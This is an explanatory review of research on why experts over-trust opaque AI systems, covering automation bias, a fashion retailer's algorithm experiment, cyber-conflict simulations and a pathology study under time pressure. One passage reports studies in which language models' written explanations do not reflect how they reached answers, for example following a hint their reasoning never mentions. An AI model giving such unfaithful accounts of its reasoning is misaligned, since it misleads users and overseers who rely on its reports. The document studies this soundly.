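# Why experts over-trust AI systems they cannot see into, and what complexity and stress do to that trust

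## What counts as over-trusting a black box?

Over-trust in artificial intelligence (AI) means trusting an AI system, or acting on its output, more than the system's reliability on the case at hand warrants. The concern predates today's AI. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, date the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, which examined how far users should rely on decision aids. Doctors, judges and pilots now make decisions using recommendations from systems, often without being able to see how the systems reached them.

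Some research, including an experiment inside a fashion company, suggests that experienced professionals may follow an AI system that gives no reasons over a method or source they know well, especially when the task is complex or stressful. This claim has four conditions: the user is an expert, the system does not show how it reached its output, the expert has a familiar alternative (a rule of thumb, an instrument, a colleague or their own judgement), and the work is complex or stressful. Few studies test all four together, and expertise is the condition most often missing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) collected 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should and not when they shouldn't, and 20 of those studies used lay people or crowd workers.

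### Opaque, interpretable, explained

A black box is a system whose user sees the output but not how the system reached it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says a system can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because it is secret. Deep neural networks are so large that a person couldn't understand one even by reading every weight, which is why *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes them as explainable in theory but not necessarily interpretable.

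An interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, is simple enough for its user to follow from input to output. Rudin's example has three rules, uses only a defendant's age and number of past crimes, and predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She concludes that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models, at least where the data consist of well-defined, meaningful features. The Air Force paper still describes black boxes as often more accurate, though with exceptions. The disagreement matters because an expert may be right to drop a familiar method for a black box that is better at the task.

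An explanation is a reason shown with a system's output, and it may not reflect how the system produced that output. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that engineers build to imitate the first. Rudin gives the example of a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but never uses race. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so the imitating model could match most of the predictions with a rule about race. A judge would then read that the system predicts this defendant will be arrested because he is black, which would be a false account of how it made the prediction. Rudin also argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would itself be an interpretable model, so nobody would need the black box. It follows that every such explanation differs from the original somewhere, though the difference may not matter in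 a particular case.

An explanation can also be accurate but give almost no information. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classification. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them.

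Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write their own explanations in fluent prose, and here the gap is harder to notice. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects the process behind the output. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, an explanation can easily be one without the other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts evidence from experiments in which researchers cut a model's written reasoning short, or planted errors in it, and often got the same answer. In other experiments, they added a hint to the question, and the model's answer followed the hint but its reasoning never mentioned it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) suggests this happens because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without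 access to information about how it made that prediction.

However, models' explanations of themselves do carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a test in which some models had to predict how another model would behave, with and without that model's explanation of itself. The explanations helped for every model tested, but even for the best of them, they corrected only roughly a third of the wrong predictions. A professional who reads such an explanation knows more than before but still cannot follow the system from input to output, so the system is still a black box by the definition above.

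### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the system's output, and either can occur without the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, neither of which requires much trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. Other people say they trust a system but do not use it. A questionnaire on its own is therefore weak evidence about what professionals do.

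Over-trust compares how much a person trusts a system with how trustworthy the system is. Wong and colleagues draw this as a graph with actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and perceived trustworthiness on the vertical. The two match on the diagonal, points above it represent over-trust, and points below it represent under-trust. The graph is useful, but it puts each system at a single point, and reliability varies from case to case. A diagnostic system may be excellent on ordinary scans and poor on scans from an unfamiliar machine. A doctor whose confidence is right for the average scan then over-trusts the system on scans from that machine, which is why the definition at the start refers to the case at hand.

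For numerical judgements the standard measure of reliance is the weight of advice, how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 55%. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the advice. Negative values mean they moved away from the advice, and values above 1 mean they overshot it. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the measure excludes cases where the person and the AI already agreed.

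Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) discuss these limits in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathology experts, and warn that the common practice of clipping values to the range from 0 to 1 can hide the true size of the effect. A variant of the formula uses absolute distances to stay within that range, but it can give the same value for different responses. It gives 0.75 whether the pathologist moves to 55% or overshoots to 70%, while the original formula gives 1.5 for 70%. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues note that people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and that general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54%.

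These figures don't show whether it was wise to move the estimate. The pathologist who stopped at 55% moved too little if the true share of tumour cells is 60%, and should not have moved at all if it is 40%.

### Automation bias, negative consultation and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines it more loosely as the tendency to over-rely on automation, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses nearly the same words. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats the contrary evidence as part of the concept. On this stricter definition, a pilot who obeys a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias only if other available evidence, such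 as the flight instruments, contradicts it. This definition suits the claim about experts, because the contrary evidence would come from a familiar rival source.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user knows of it and follows the system anyway. A professional who no longer checks the familiar method has become careless, but one who checks it, finds that it gives a different answer and still follows the machine has decided that the machine is the better authority. Telling that person to check more often will not help much. The error may be one of commission, where the user acts on a wrong prompt, or of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt came, as when a pilot misses a drift in altitude because the autopilot gave no alert.

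In a negative consultation, a person answers correctly alone, then changes to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. A positive consultation is the reverse, a change from wrong to right. Goddard and colleagues proposed negative consultations as a measure of automation bias. This measure ties the error to the advice, but it requires a record of the person's unaided answer, so it cannot be used in experiments that show the advice from the start.

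Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person or from one's own judgement. To establish it, a study has to keep the advice the same and vary the source, because rejecting good advice does not by itself show aversion to algorithms. The doctor in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis is under-reliant, but might have rejected the same diagnosis from a colleague.

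### A worked example

In this made-up example, an expert and an AI system each answer 100 ordinary yes-or-no cases, then 100 unusual ones of a kind the system's developers did not plan for.

| Invented counts | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74 | 40 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 10 |
| Only the expert right | 6 | 30 |
| Neither right | 4 | 20 |
| Correct if the expert always follows the AI | 90 | 50 |
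| Correct if the expert never follows it | 80 | 70 |

On the ordinary cases, always following the AI gains ten correct answers. It also produces six negative consultations, which are mistakes for the six patients concerned. But if nothing in those cases could have alerted the expert, following the AI was still the best policy available. On the unusual cases, always following the AI loses twenty correct answers, and it counts as over-trust only there.

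*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes this reasoning exact. It defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and over-reliance as a higher probability than a rational decision maker with the same information would show. In the example, the expert and the AI differ on 22 ordinary cases, where the AI is right on 16, and on 40 unusual cases, where it is right on 10. A human-AI team should at least match the better of its members working alone, which means getting 90 ordinary cases and 70 unusual ones right. An expert who could always tell which side of a disagreement was right would reach 96 and 80. If a visible sign, such as a blurred image, marked the six ordinary disagreements that the AI gets wrong, following the AI on those six would also be over-trust.

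A high rate of agreement with the AI does not by itself prove over-trust. An expert who never looked at the AI's output would still give the same answer in 78 of the ordinary cases. Both would be right in 74 and wrong in 4, and their wrong answers would match because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. An expert who always follows the AI agrees with it in all 100 cases in either column. Raees and Papangelis criticize agreement rates for the same reason, along with the rate at which people switch their answers. Both measures appear in 8 of their 22 studies.

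Even direct counts of over-reliance depend on the definition used. The older convention that Raees and Papangelis describe counts every case in which the person ends up with the AI's wrong answer. For the expert who always follows the AI, that is 50 of the unusual cases. A newer convention leaves out the cases the person would have got wrong anyway, which reduces the count to 30. The second count is the relevant one for judging whether the AI led an expert astray.

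Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose a tenth of cases are unusual. Always following the AI would then give the right answer 86% of the time, and the expert alone would be right 79% of the time. A manager who saw only those totals would tell staff to defer more. But experts who deferred on ordinary cases and used their own judgement on unusual ones would be right 88% of the time.

### What "complex or stressful" covers

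The fourth condition in the claim is the loosest because it combines several things that can occur separately. Task complexity is how much information a person has to combine, and how intricately. Difficulty, a related measure, is usually the share of people who get the answer wrong. Workload is the amount a person has to do at once, and time pressure is having less time than the work needs. Perceived uncertainty is how unsure the decision maker feels about what will happen. High stakes mean that an error would have serious consequences. Physiological stress is a bodily response that researchers can detect in heart rate or stress hormones, and someone can feel deeply unsure without showing it. A radiologist with one ambiguous scan and a free afternoon has a complex task and no time pressure, while a pharmacist who must check two hundred routine prescriptions before closing has a heavy workload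 and time pressure but very little complexity.

Studies often fail to distinguish between workload, task complexity, time pressure and stress. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, task complexity and time constraints together as factors that make automation bias more likely. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit on half of their images and describe its effects in terms of time pressure, cognitive load and "time stress". Time limits are useful to test, but their effects don't by themselves show what stress does.

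The distinctions matter because the pressures may affect reliance in different ways, and not always in the same direction. A deadline can stop an expert from consulting the familiar source, and Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the resulting error automation bias if the workload was unreasonable. High stakes may give the expert a reason to check more carefully, and Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them. Complexity changes the expert's accuracy, and perhaps the AI's. If harder cases cut the expert's score from 80 to 60 and leave the AI's at 90, it is sensible for the expert to rely on the AI more. A study that finds more reliance under pressure can therefore show over-trust only if it also measured how often the expert and the AI were right under that pressure.

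## Have experts followed an unexplained system over a method they knew?

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. Employees at a fashion company used two models that recommended how many of each product to send to each store. One was interpretable and the other was a black box, and they performed about equally well. When employees perceived high uncertainty, they accepted more of the black box's recommendations than of the interpretable model's, and they did better at the task. Earlier research had led DeStefano and colleagues to expect that people would more readily follow a model they could understand.

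### The experiment at Tapestry

In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the New York group that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. A store that gets too few runs out and loses sales, while one that gets too many holds stock that another store could have sold.

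Half of the allocators' decisions came with a recommendation from the interpretable model, which was a weighted moving average of sales over the previous three weeks:

forecast = (a × last week's sales) + (b × sales the week before) + (c × sales the week before that)

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. In an invented example, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a store sold 20 handbags last week, 12 the week before and 10 the week before that. The forecast is then 10 + 3.6 + 2 = 15.6, or about 16 handbags, which an allocator could check on a pocket calculator.

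The other half came with a recommendation from a machine-learning model, which relied on patterns it had found in past data instead of a written rule. It used 16 weeks of data and other information, such as sales promotions and holidays. An allocator who saw it recommend 16 handbags had no practical way to work out why it hadn't recommended 12.

When allocators used the interpretable model, they overruled it more often than the black box, and their stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue. The two models performed at a similar level, so DeStefano and colleagues could rule out the simplest explanation, that the black box gave better advice. Brown writes that the allocators trusted the black box more, but acceptance measures reliance rather than trust. Some allocators may have accepted its figures without much faith in them because they could find nothing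 specific to object to.

### What the allocators gave up

According to Brown, both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgements. The source the allocators knew was therefore their own opinion, which they had in both halves of the experiment. They set it aside for a black box, and did so more readily than for a system they could understand.

The two models in the experiment advised on different halves of the decisions, so the allocators weren't choosing between them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that staff dropped a simple rule they had used for years to follow a black box. An allocator who accepted most of the black box's figures on one half, and fewer of the moving average's on the other, might still side with the moving average if the two gave different figures for the same store. Allocators might also use the simple figure to check the black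 box's, and become more suspicious of the black box when the two were far apart.

It is also unclear how well the allocators knew the moving average, because Brown describes the formula but not its history at Tapestry. A method can be easy to follow without being familiar. A nurse can understand a new scoring chart on first reading, but she has no memory of the patients it got wrong, and that memory is much of what makes a familiar method worth keeping. If the allocators had worked with the moving average for years, some of their rejections may reflect experience of its failures. If it was new to them, they were rejecting a transparent but unfamiliar system, which is weaker evidence of how experts treat a method they know.

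The expertise condition is more clearly met, since the allocators made these decisions as part of their jobs. However, the experiment compared two models rather than two groups of people, so it can't show whether a newcomer would have deferred more or less than a veteran.

### Was it over-trust?

The allocators did better when they deferred more, so the experiment found deference but did not show over-trust. Showing over-trust would require evidence that allocators followed the black box when they had good reason to believe their own figure was better, and sales totals can't provide that evidence.

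Suppose an allocator and a model disagree 100 times, and the model's figure is better in 60 cases. An allocator who accepts 50 of the model's recommendations at random gets the better figure 50 times, 30 from the model and 20 from their own judgement. An allocator who accepts 80 at random gets it 56 times, 48 from the model and 8 from their own judgement. The second allocator does better without any ability to tell good advice from bad. The higher sales at Tapestry are therefore consistent with allocators choosing carefully when to defer or barely checking the recommendations.

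The clearer mistake at Tapestry was that allocators relied too little on the interpretable model, overruling it when following it would have sold more. Giving staff a black box because they overrule it less helps only while it performs better than they do. If a sudden change in fashion made its 16 weeks of data misleading, staff who readily accepted its figures would lose sales and have no way to see the fault in the model.

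### Overconfident troubleshooting

To find out why the allocators behaved this way, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. They drew two explanations from the interviews. The first, which they call overconfident troubleshooting, is that people reject an interpretable model's recommendation because they believe they understand the processes behind it better than they do.

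When the moving average gave a surprising figure, the allocators tried to work out why, and often made up stories linking the sales figures to the recommendation. They used those stories to overrule the model. In the invented example, the forecast is 16 handbags and an allocator had planned to send 10. She sees that last week's sales of 20 pulled the forecast up, remembers a street festival near the store, and decides that the jump was a one-off. She sends 10. She may be right, but sales of 10, 12 and then 20 might also mean that the handbag is catching on, and she probably keeps no record of how often such stories turn out to be true. If the forecast of 16 had come from the black box, she could not have traced it to a particular sales figure that the festival might explain.

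The sales results support calling the allocators overconfident. An expert who spots a real flaw in a model should overrule it. For example, a moving average doesn't account for the calendar, so an allocator has good reason to raise its figure just before Christmas. If most of the allocators' corrections had been like that, overruling the model would have raised sales, but it lowered them.

People can also make bad corrections because they misread sales data. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of how retail staff reorder stock, found that after a store ran out of a product, staff ordered less of it than the automated system proposed, and that this hurt performance. It attributes the pattern to censorship bias, which arises because sales records stop when the shelf is empty. A store that receives eight jars of honey and sells the last one on Wednesday records sales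 of eight for the week, even if twenty customers wanted a jar. Staff who take eight as the demand will order too few and cause another shortage. People can make this mistake without any view about how the algorithm works, so a harmful override is not by itself evidence of overconfidence.

The same gap in the data could justify some overrides at Tapestry. Unless someone corrects for stockouts, an average of past sales will understate demand at any store that sold out. An allocator who knew a store had sold out would then be right to send more than the model recommended. Sending less because of the low average would be a mistake. A study that recorded the direction of each override and what the allocator knew at the time could separate good troubleshooting from bad.

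### Social proofing

The other explanation from the interviews is social proofing, DeStefano and colleagues' term for including respected peers in the development and testing of an algorithm, which may make other employees more likely to accept its advice. The idea comes from research on social proof, people's tendency to follow others in ambiguous situations because they assume the others know more. The allocators couldn't examine how the black box worked, but knowing that people with their own kind of knowledge and experience had helped to develop and test it made them less uncertain about its recommendations.

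An allocator who accepts the black box because a colleague she respects has tested it is relying partly on the colleague, who is also a familiar source. She has set aside her own judgement in favour of a machine that someone she trusts vouched for. This is more ordinary than trusting a machine she knows nothing about, and it is often sensible.

How sensible it is to follow a model that colleagues helped build depends on how much of their knowledge ended up in it. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran (2024) studied this in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, based on four years of fieldwork at a large fashion company they call Weave. (Vendraminelli also worked on the Tapestry experiment.) The company's AI developers needed to learn from allocators, store managers and finance staff but had no authority to make them cooperate. The study compares a project in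 which the developers drew out the experts' knowledge with one in which the same developers failed to. They did better when it was clear whose job the task was, the task was central to that job, and the people who did it all worked in much the same way.

Cooperation doesn't guarantee success either. Narayanan and colleagues note that some experts hold back because they fear a machine will replace them, and that others can't put what they know into words. So experts can take part in a project without contributing much of their expertise to the finished model. Other employees may see only that their colleagues took part, and be equally reassured whether the project went well or badly. If it went badly, that reassurance would lead them to over-trust the model.

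The Tapestry experiment can't show how much each explanation contributed, because the models differed in whether people could follow them, in how much data they used and in what the allocators knew about their colleagues' role. Brown quotes the researchers as saying that peer involvement and opacity together made the allocators more likely to accept the black box. To separate these two effects, a company could give two groups the interpretable model and two the black box, and tell only one group in each pair that colleagues had helped to build it. If opacity mattered more, the allocators would accept the black box more often whether or not they had heard about their colleagues' help. If colleagues' involvement mattered more, hearing about it would also raise acceptance of the interpretable model.

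DeStefano and colleagues did the interviews after they had the puzzling result, in order to explain it, and only ten of the interviewees were decision makers. Both explanations are plausible, but they need a test on new data because the researchers developed them to fit this result.

### Could a rational expert prefer the black box?

An economic model suggests that experts might defer more to a black box even when they are neither overconfident nor following the crowd. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an expert and an AI can disagree for two reasons. An attention difference occurs when the AI picks up something the expert overlooked, such as a clause in a contract or a spot on an X-ray. A comprehension difference occurs when both have the same facts but weigh them differently, as when a hiring manager treats a gap in employment as a warning sign and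 the AI gives it no weight.

In Li and colleagues' model, a case is either positive or negative and has two features. The critical feature reveals the answer, and the other is noise. The expert's attention skill is her chance of noticing each positive feature, and her comprehension skill is her chance of knowing which feature is critical. The AI has its own levels of both skills. The expert makes an initial decision, receives the AI's recommendation, updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and decides "positive" if the chance of a positive case is at least one half. An uninterpretable AI gives her only its recommendation, while an interpretable one also shows her which features it detected and which one it treated as critical.

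An attention difference always persuades her, because the AI has pointed to evidence that she missed. A comprehension difference persuades her only if her comprehension is sufficiently worse than the AI's. When the AI is uninterpretable, she can't tell which kind of disagreement she faces, so she has to average over the two:

chance that the AI is right = w × (chance if she overlooked something) + (1 − w) × (chance if they weigh the facts differently)

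Here w is the probability that she overlooked something. Suppose that, when the AI says "positive" and she has said "negative", the AI is right 80% of the time if she overlooked something and 40% of the time if the disagreement comes from weighing the facts differently. She should follow the unexplained recommendation whenever 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) is at least 0.5, or w is at least a quarter. A hurried expert who thinks half her disagreements with the AI come from oversights gives it a 60% chance of being right and follows it. A meticulous expert who thinks only a tenth of hers do gives it a 44% chance and keeps her own answer. Li and colleagues call this dependence on the expert's skill the attribution effect.

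The table shows how 100 disagreements would turn out for the hurried expert. The numbers are invented and simplify the model.

| | She overlooked something | They weigh the facts differently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| AI right | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Expert right | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Correct if she sees the AI's reasons | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Correct if she sees only the recommendation | 40 | 20 | 60 |

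When she can see the AI's reasons, she follows it on oversights and keeps her own answer on the rest. When she can't, she follows it every time and gets ten more cases wrong. Those errors come from the missing information. They aren't over-reliance as Guo and colleagues define it, because she makes the best use of the information she has.

Li and colleagues identify two ways this loss could become a gain. The first is through career concerns. A manager who keeps deferring to an algorithm may make her own expertise look redundant, so less skilled experts reject good advice to look like skilled ones, who rely on their own judgement. When the AI is uninterpretable, skilled experts accept its advice more often too, so accepting it is less of a sign of low skill. The second is through further investigation. An expert who can see the AI's evidence can judge whether its recommendation looks sensible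 without checking that evidence herself, so she has less to gain from ordering another test or asking a colleague than an expert who sees only the recommendation. This runs against the common worry that black boxes make people stop checking, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger in practice.

The theory fits Tapestry in one respect. An allocator who knew the last three weeks' sales also knew everything that went into the moving average, so she could attribute most disagreements with it to a difference in judgement. The black box's recommendation might have reflected a promotion or a holiday she had forgotten, so it was reasonable to trust it more when she disagreed with it, even if the two models performed equally well overall.

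The theory fits less well with the finding that overruling the interpretable model made results worse at Tapestry. A rational expert who can see an AI's reasons, and has no reputation to protect, should overrule it only when she is more likely than the AI to be right, so her overrides should improve results on average. That leaves overconfidence, or a wish to look competent, as part of the explanation. DeStefano and colleagues found overconfidence in their interviews, though an employee who rejects advice to protect her reputation might not admit it to an interviewer.

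Li and colleagues cite research in which drivers were less likely to follow an AI's recommendations when these contradicted their own past experience and what other drivers were doing. At Tapestry, the black box also contradicted the allocators' own judgement, but their peers had helped to build it.

### Uncertainty is not stress

DeStefano and colleagues describe the condition at Tapestry as high perceived uncertainty, not stress, so we can't infer anything from the result about people who are frightened or exhausted.

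It also doesn't show that uncertainty caused the deference. People were unsure when they made these decisions, and they accepted more advice from the black box than from the interpretable model. If uncertainty were the cause, that gap would have to shrink when the same people felt surer of the outcome. Brown notes that algorithm aversion is especially common in highly uncertain fields such as medicine and financial investing, so uncertainty alone can hardly be enough to push people towards a machine. Social proofing may explain how uncertainty could work both ways, since unsure people look for reassurance and lean towards the machine if people they respect endorse it.

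### Experts and AI in cyber conflict

*Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) reports two experiments on how decision makers respond to AI systems in a cyber conflict. Participants with technical expertise were better at judging how useful and credible input was. Whyte takes this as a sign that training can overcome bias.

Expertise helped participants less when they believed a human was involved in the process, even though AI was supplying inputs. That belief also made them willing to act on less information. Whyte worries about this because real human oversight of AI in national security is hard to build. A person may formally have the power to intervene but lack the time or knowledge to do it well, and people later in the process will still be reassured.

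Like the people at Tapestry who were reassured by respected peers, participants in Whyte's experiments took reassurance from the presence of other people, which gave them little evidence of whether the output was right. The reassurance went together with better results at Tapestry, but in Whyte's experiments it weakened the one thing that had helped participants judge the input well. This suggests that knowing a human was involved is a poor guide unless one also knows what that human did.

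These findings cover expertise in a high-stakes setting. They concern how well people judged an input and how much information they wanted before acting, not whether they would follow an unexplained AI over a source they knew. Participants also may not have felt under pressure, even though the scenario was about cyber conflict.

Whyte also ran a simulation in which nearly 700 professionals in homeland security or emergency management had to respond to a foreign government's interference in an election in their country. The participants came from the United States, Britain, Germany and Slovenia, according to the Wilder School, the school of government at Virginia Commonwealth University, where Whyte works. In one version, human hackers were behind the attack. In another, they had some help from AI. In the third, Whyte told the participants that a "strategic" AI program was directing the whole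 attack.

Professionals who faced the strategic AI tended to doubt their training, hesitated to act and were more likely to ask for additional intelligence. Those in the other two groups generally followed their training. Experience and education affected how people handled the AI-assisted attack, but not how they handled the AI-directed one. But a small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession and human expertise in general took risks and rushed ahead, against their training.

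The AI in this simulation was an attacker, so nobody had any advice from it to accept or reject. Experience helped the professionals when the threat resembled something they knew, but stopped helping when the threat seemed wholly new. If experts react to an AI adviser in the same way, their experience would protect them least with the systems they understand least. That is a guess, since it applies a result about an AI attacker to an AI adviser, and most of these professionals responded to the unfamiliar machine with more caution, which is the opposite of over-trust.

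In another article, "Bolts from the blue", Whyte does put AI on the decision maker's own side. According to the VCU Wilder School, he ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals and compared crises with no AI, with AI as a support tool, and with AI that had the authority to make decisions. The design puts professionals in a crisis with an unfamiliar system and varies how much authority the AI has. To test the full claim, it would also have to vary whether the AI shows its reasons and give the professionals a trusted source that contradicts it.

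Neither the Tapestry experiment nor Whyte's work combines all four conditions. In Tapestry, working professionals used a real black box that conflicted with their own judgement, but the pressure on them came from uncertainty about sales. Whyte's crises involved professionals and higher stakes, but no choice between an unexplained recommendation and a familiar source. A hospital could run the missing test by giving experienced doctors an unexplained AI recommendation that contradicts a scoring method they have used for years. The doctors would have plenty of time on some cases and less on others, and the hospital would record how often the doctor, the method and the AI were each right.

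## Do hard tasks, uncertainty and time pressure make people lean on AI more?

Researchers have run parts of this missing test by varying one kind of pressure at a time. People usually relied on AI more when a task was harder or its outcome less predictable, and pathologists seem to have relied on it slightly more when they had to hurry. This greater reliance isn't necessarily over-trust, because pressure also makes people's own answers worse. Apart from the pathologists, the participants were lay people.

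### Harder tasks

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three online experiments in which participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. Participants saw advice attributed to an algorithm, advice attributed to a crowd of other people, or both. As the counting got harder, they relied more on the algorithm relative to the crowd, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the advice and for participants' own accuracy and skill with numbers.

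The shift was probably sensible. Someone can count eight people at a glance but not eight hundred, and most people would expect a machine to be better at counting the larger crowd. Participants also discounted bad advice more heavily when it was attributed to the algorithm than when it was attributed to the crowd, so they weren't following the algorithm blindly. Showing over-trust would require evidence that the algorithm got worse on hard photographs and that participants had some way to notice.

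The experiments tested the effect of difficulty and included a competing source, but the participants weren't experts and the competing source was a crowd of strangers. A doctor who prefers an AI system to a colleague on a hard scan, by contrast, knows how often that colleague has been right. Counting people in a photograph also gets harder when there are more of them, but not much more complex.

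### Uncertain outcomes

In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked 609 people recruited online to manage an imaginary bread shop. Each day they ordered loaves before they knew how many they could sell. For half of them, daily demand was between 450 and 550 loaves, and for the other half it was between 50 and 950. Average demand was 500 for both groups, so the task was equally complex but much less predictable for the second group.

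After working alone for five days, 516 of the participants received advice from an AI system for 30 days. Each day they chose an order quantity, saw the AI's recommendation, and either kept their own number or switched to the AI's. A black-box group knew only in general terms that an AI was advising them. Other groups saw explanations of the same algorithm or a running total of the profit the algorithm would have made. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

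| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all groups with advice | 37.5% | 48.3% |
| Followed the AI, black-box group | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Followed the AI, group shown its workings | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Followed the AI, group shown its workings and purpose | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Trust afterwards, all groups with advice | 4.82 | 3.82 |
| Trust afterwards, black-box group | 4.74 | 3.49 |

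People who faced highly uncertain demand followed the AI more than those who faced low uncertainty, but said they trusted it less. They were right to follow it more, since Altintas and colleagues calculate that following it every day would have raised profits by about 3% under low uncertainty and 27% under high uncertainty. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI would have. Even the high-uncertainty group rejected about half of the AI's recommendations, so the mistake was relying on it too little.

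The result is also a reason to doubt questionnaires. A company that had only the trust ratings would conclude that uncertainty puts staff off AI, when their orders suggest the opposite. Both measures can be accurate, because people rated the AI on its own but chose an order by comparing the AI with themselves. When demand is erratic, even the best possible order is often badly wrong. If the AI recommends 500 loaves and only 90 sell, 410 are wasted and people rate the AI lower. But their own orders miss just as badly, so they may still expect the AI to do better than they would.

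Part of the contradiction may also come from timing. In the regression that Altintas and colleagues fitted to the daily choices, the extra reliance under high uncertainty shrank by about 1.1 percentage points a day. By that estimate, the gap was about 27 points when the advice began on day 6 and had disappeared by about day 30. Participants rated their trust after day 45, when the gap had already closed and they had spent ten days without the AI. Averaging reliance over the whole period therefore makes behaviour and stated trust look further apart than they were at the end.

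Questionnaires are still of some use for comparing individuals. Among people who faced the same uncertainty and began with the same trust in AI, someone who always followed the system rated it about three points higher than someone who never did. A manager could therefore use trust ratings to guess which of two employees in the same job relies on a system more. Comparing average ratings between a calm department and a chaotic one is riskier, because the department with the higher ratings may rely on the system less.

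Uncertainty made people in this experiment lean on the AI more, but there is no sign that it made them lean on an unexplained AI in particular. If it had, the black-box group's lead over the groups that saw the workings should have grown when demand became erratic. The lead fell from 10 points to 4 against one of those groups and rose from about 7 points to 12 against the other, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The fashion allocators at Tapestry, by contrast, accepted more advice from a black box than from an interpretable model when they felt uncertain.

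Even the general effect is not settled. Altintas and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Dietvorst and Bharti found that people resisted algorithms more as outcomes became less predictable. The participants in the bread-shop experiment were also new to the task and had no familiar rule of thumb to give up, so experienced bakers might have reacted differently.

### Pathologists against the clock

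The closest test with experts is the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. They recruited 28 specialists who routinely work with tissue samples: 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of staff. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience. Each specialist estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task with the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Specialists make these estimates in their ordinary work because some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the share, a laboratory may believe a negative result from a sample that contained too little tumour to test.

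Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but the specialists could still answer after the countdown ended. The AI was a real system trained on only one of the three collections the images came from. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the specialists faced the kind of mistakes a hospital might see when using a system on unfamiliar slides.

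The AI was only partly a black box. It marked the cells it had counted and showed one example of a cell it had classified as tumour and one it had classified as healthy. A pathologist could see whether it had mistaken inflamed tissue for a tumour, but not why. The familiar alternative was for the specialist to judge the tissue by eye.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
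| Average error with the AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Weight on the specialist's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

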